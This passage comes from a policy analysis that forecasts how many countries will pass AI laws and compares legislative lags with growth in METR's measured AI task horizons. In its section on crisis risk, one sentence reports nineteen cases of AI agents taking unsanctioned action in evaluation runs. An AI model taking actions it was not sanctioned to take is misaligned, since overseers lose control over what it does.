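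Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the second is estimated from the countries that will actually pass laws. Early adopters may be a poor guide to those countries. South Korea has its own AI industry and a large ministry, and most countries still without a law have neither. Countries that legislate quickly may also pass weaker laws, as may have happened in Vietnam, which dropped its model duties. If hurried laws tend to drop this duty, the high case of 12 countries is too high, because it combines the fastest spread with the highest survival rate.

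The multiplication also leaves out duties created without a new general law. Japan or Vietnam could amend its existing law, and a country could regulate developers through an online safety statute. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in Schwab and colleagues' sample never define general-purpose AI, so some of these duties would be easy to overlook.

### What other forecasters expect

*How many of the following countries will enact a national-level law*, a question on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, concerns laws that restrict the deployment of high-risk AI before 2030. The community's estimate was 7.72 countries. That is close to the ten or so strict laws in the middle case, but the question covers a fixed list of countries, so it cannot serve as a global forecast. A companion question that Metaculus (2025) opened that July asks about comprehensive national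 AI laws. It is closer to what this section forecasts, but an archived copy shows no forecasters.

*When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) is a related Metaculus question, posted in December 2021, that has since been settled. The community's last forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date of 21 May. That is close, but when that forecast was made, the Parliament had already voted and only the Council's approval remained. The 55 forecasters' early guesses would be a better test, because anyone forecasting a law in Kenya or Chile is in the position they were in at the start.

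Connor and Clauset also made forecasts further ahead. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the dates on which the first five or ten states adopted a policy, and drew the number of states needed for national action at random from past cases. Their forecast for same-sex marriage, based on the first ten states, gave 2015 as the most likely year for national action, and the Supreme Court decided the matter that year. Even this successful forecast put only 44 per cent of the probability within two years of that date. For laws on the ingredients of methamphetamine, data from ten states gave a worse forecast than data from five, because fifteen states then rushed to pass laws in 2005.

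They also used the states that had acted by mid-2018 to forecast national marijuana legalisation and a national "stand your ground" self-defence law, with a median date of 2023 for both. Neither had happened by the end of that year. These two misses show that steady spread among states is weak evidence that a national government will follow, but they don't discredit the method, because a median leaves half the probability for later dates.

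Other Metaculus questions concern the countries that host the developers. In mid-October 2025, forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, and a 16 per cent chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030. These odds matter for the developer duty because a country with no developer would find it much easier to demand test results that American law already required.

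### Where the forecast could fail

The most obvious weakness is the small number of laws. One more law among the outsiders would have raised the hazard by a quarter. People could disagree about whether Peru's short 2023 law and its later regulation count as a general law, and counting them would add one.

Shared shocks are a bigger problem, because they break the assumption that countries decide separately. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a serious AI accident raises every country's hazard to 10 per cent for four years, and otherwise the hazard stays at 1 per cent. The forecast for 2030 is then 6 new laws without the accident and 56 with it. The average is about 16, which is far from either outcome. In that case a forecaster should publish both numbers with their odds.

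A major AI crisis is plausible. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, and that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. The rise in incidents partly reflects better reporting, so it is weaker evidence for a crisis than it looks. Schwab and colleagues also cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a crisis that crosses borders.

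American pressure probably lowers the chance that a country adopts the developer duty more than the chance that it adopts the general law. The duty would mostly bind American companies, and a small country that depends on their products has little to gain from a dispute with Washington over them. Washington has less reason to object to a general law on how local banks and hospitals use AI. The forecasts above do not account for this pressure because it changes with each administration and no past regulatory regime offers a clean measure of it.

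The EU's retreat also affects the targets differently. With the high-risk duties postponed, a government that wants to see results before it copies will have almost none until 2029, which is a reason to expect the hazard for general laws to stay low through 2028 and perhaps rise afterwards. However, the EU has begun enforcing the duties on model developers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on the Act's transparency rules. A well-publicised fine against a large developer would show other governments that the duty can work, while a long court defeat would show the opposite.

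### The lag measured against AI's progress

How much a delay matters depends on how far the technology moves in the meantime. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On its mostly software tasks, this time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has since reached as much as 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

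| Lag | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Japan's AI law in force | 3.9 | 15 times |
| 18 months | South Korea's, Kazakhstan's and Taiwan's AI laws in force | 5 | 32 times |
| 20 months | Japan's version of ISO/IEC 42001 | 5.6 | 47 times |
| 38 months | Vietnam's deadline for existing hospital systems | 10.6 | About 1,500 times |

The last row extends the trend and is not a prediction, because a trend this steep may not last three years. The 18-month row is more useful because 18 months is the most common lag among the five general AI laws. Five doublings from 27 hours would take models to tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

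The estimated doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Within that margin, an 18-month lag covers 4.5 to 5.6 doublings. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

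A more serious objection is that the tests overstate what models do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. If he is right, a lag matters less than the table suggests. But even with a doubling time of nine months, more than twice METR's estimate, the length of tasks models can complete would quadruple in 18 months.

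Longer tasks are not the same as greater danger, so a rule is not necessarily 32 times less useful after 18 months. Some duties stay useful for a long time. A requirement to report serious incidents, for example, works as well for a model that can do five months of work as for one that can do a day's. Rules that name particular tests or fixed thresholds become outdated quickly, and METR's researchers find that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

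Legislators can keep such details in a schedule that a ministry updates by decree. This shortens the lag for the technical content without reopening the law, provided the ministry has people who can do the work. Even with annual revisions, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would double more than three times between revisions at METR's rate, growing about tenfold.
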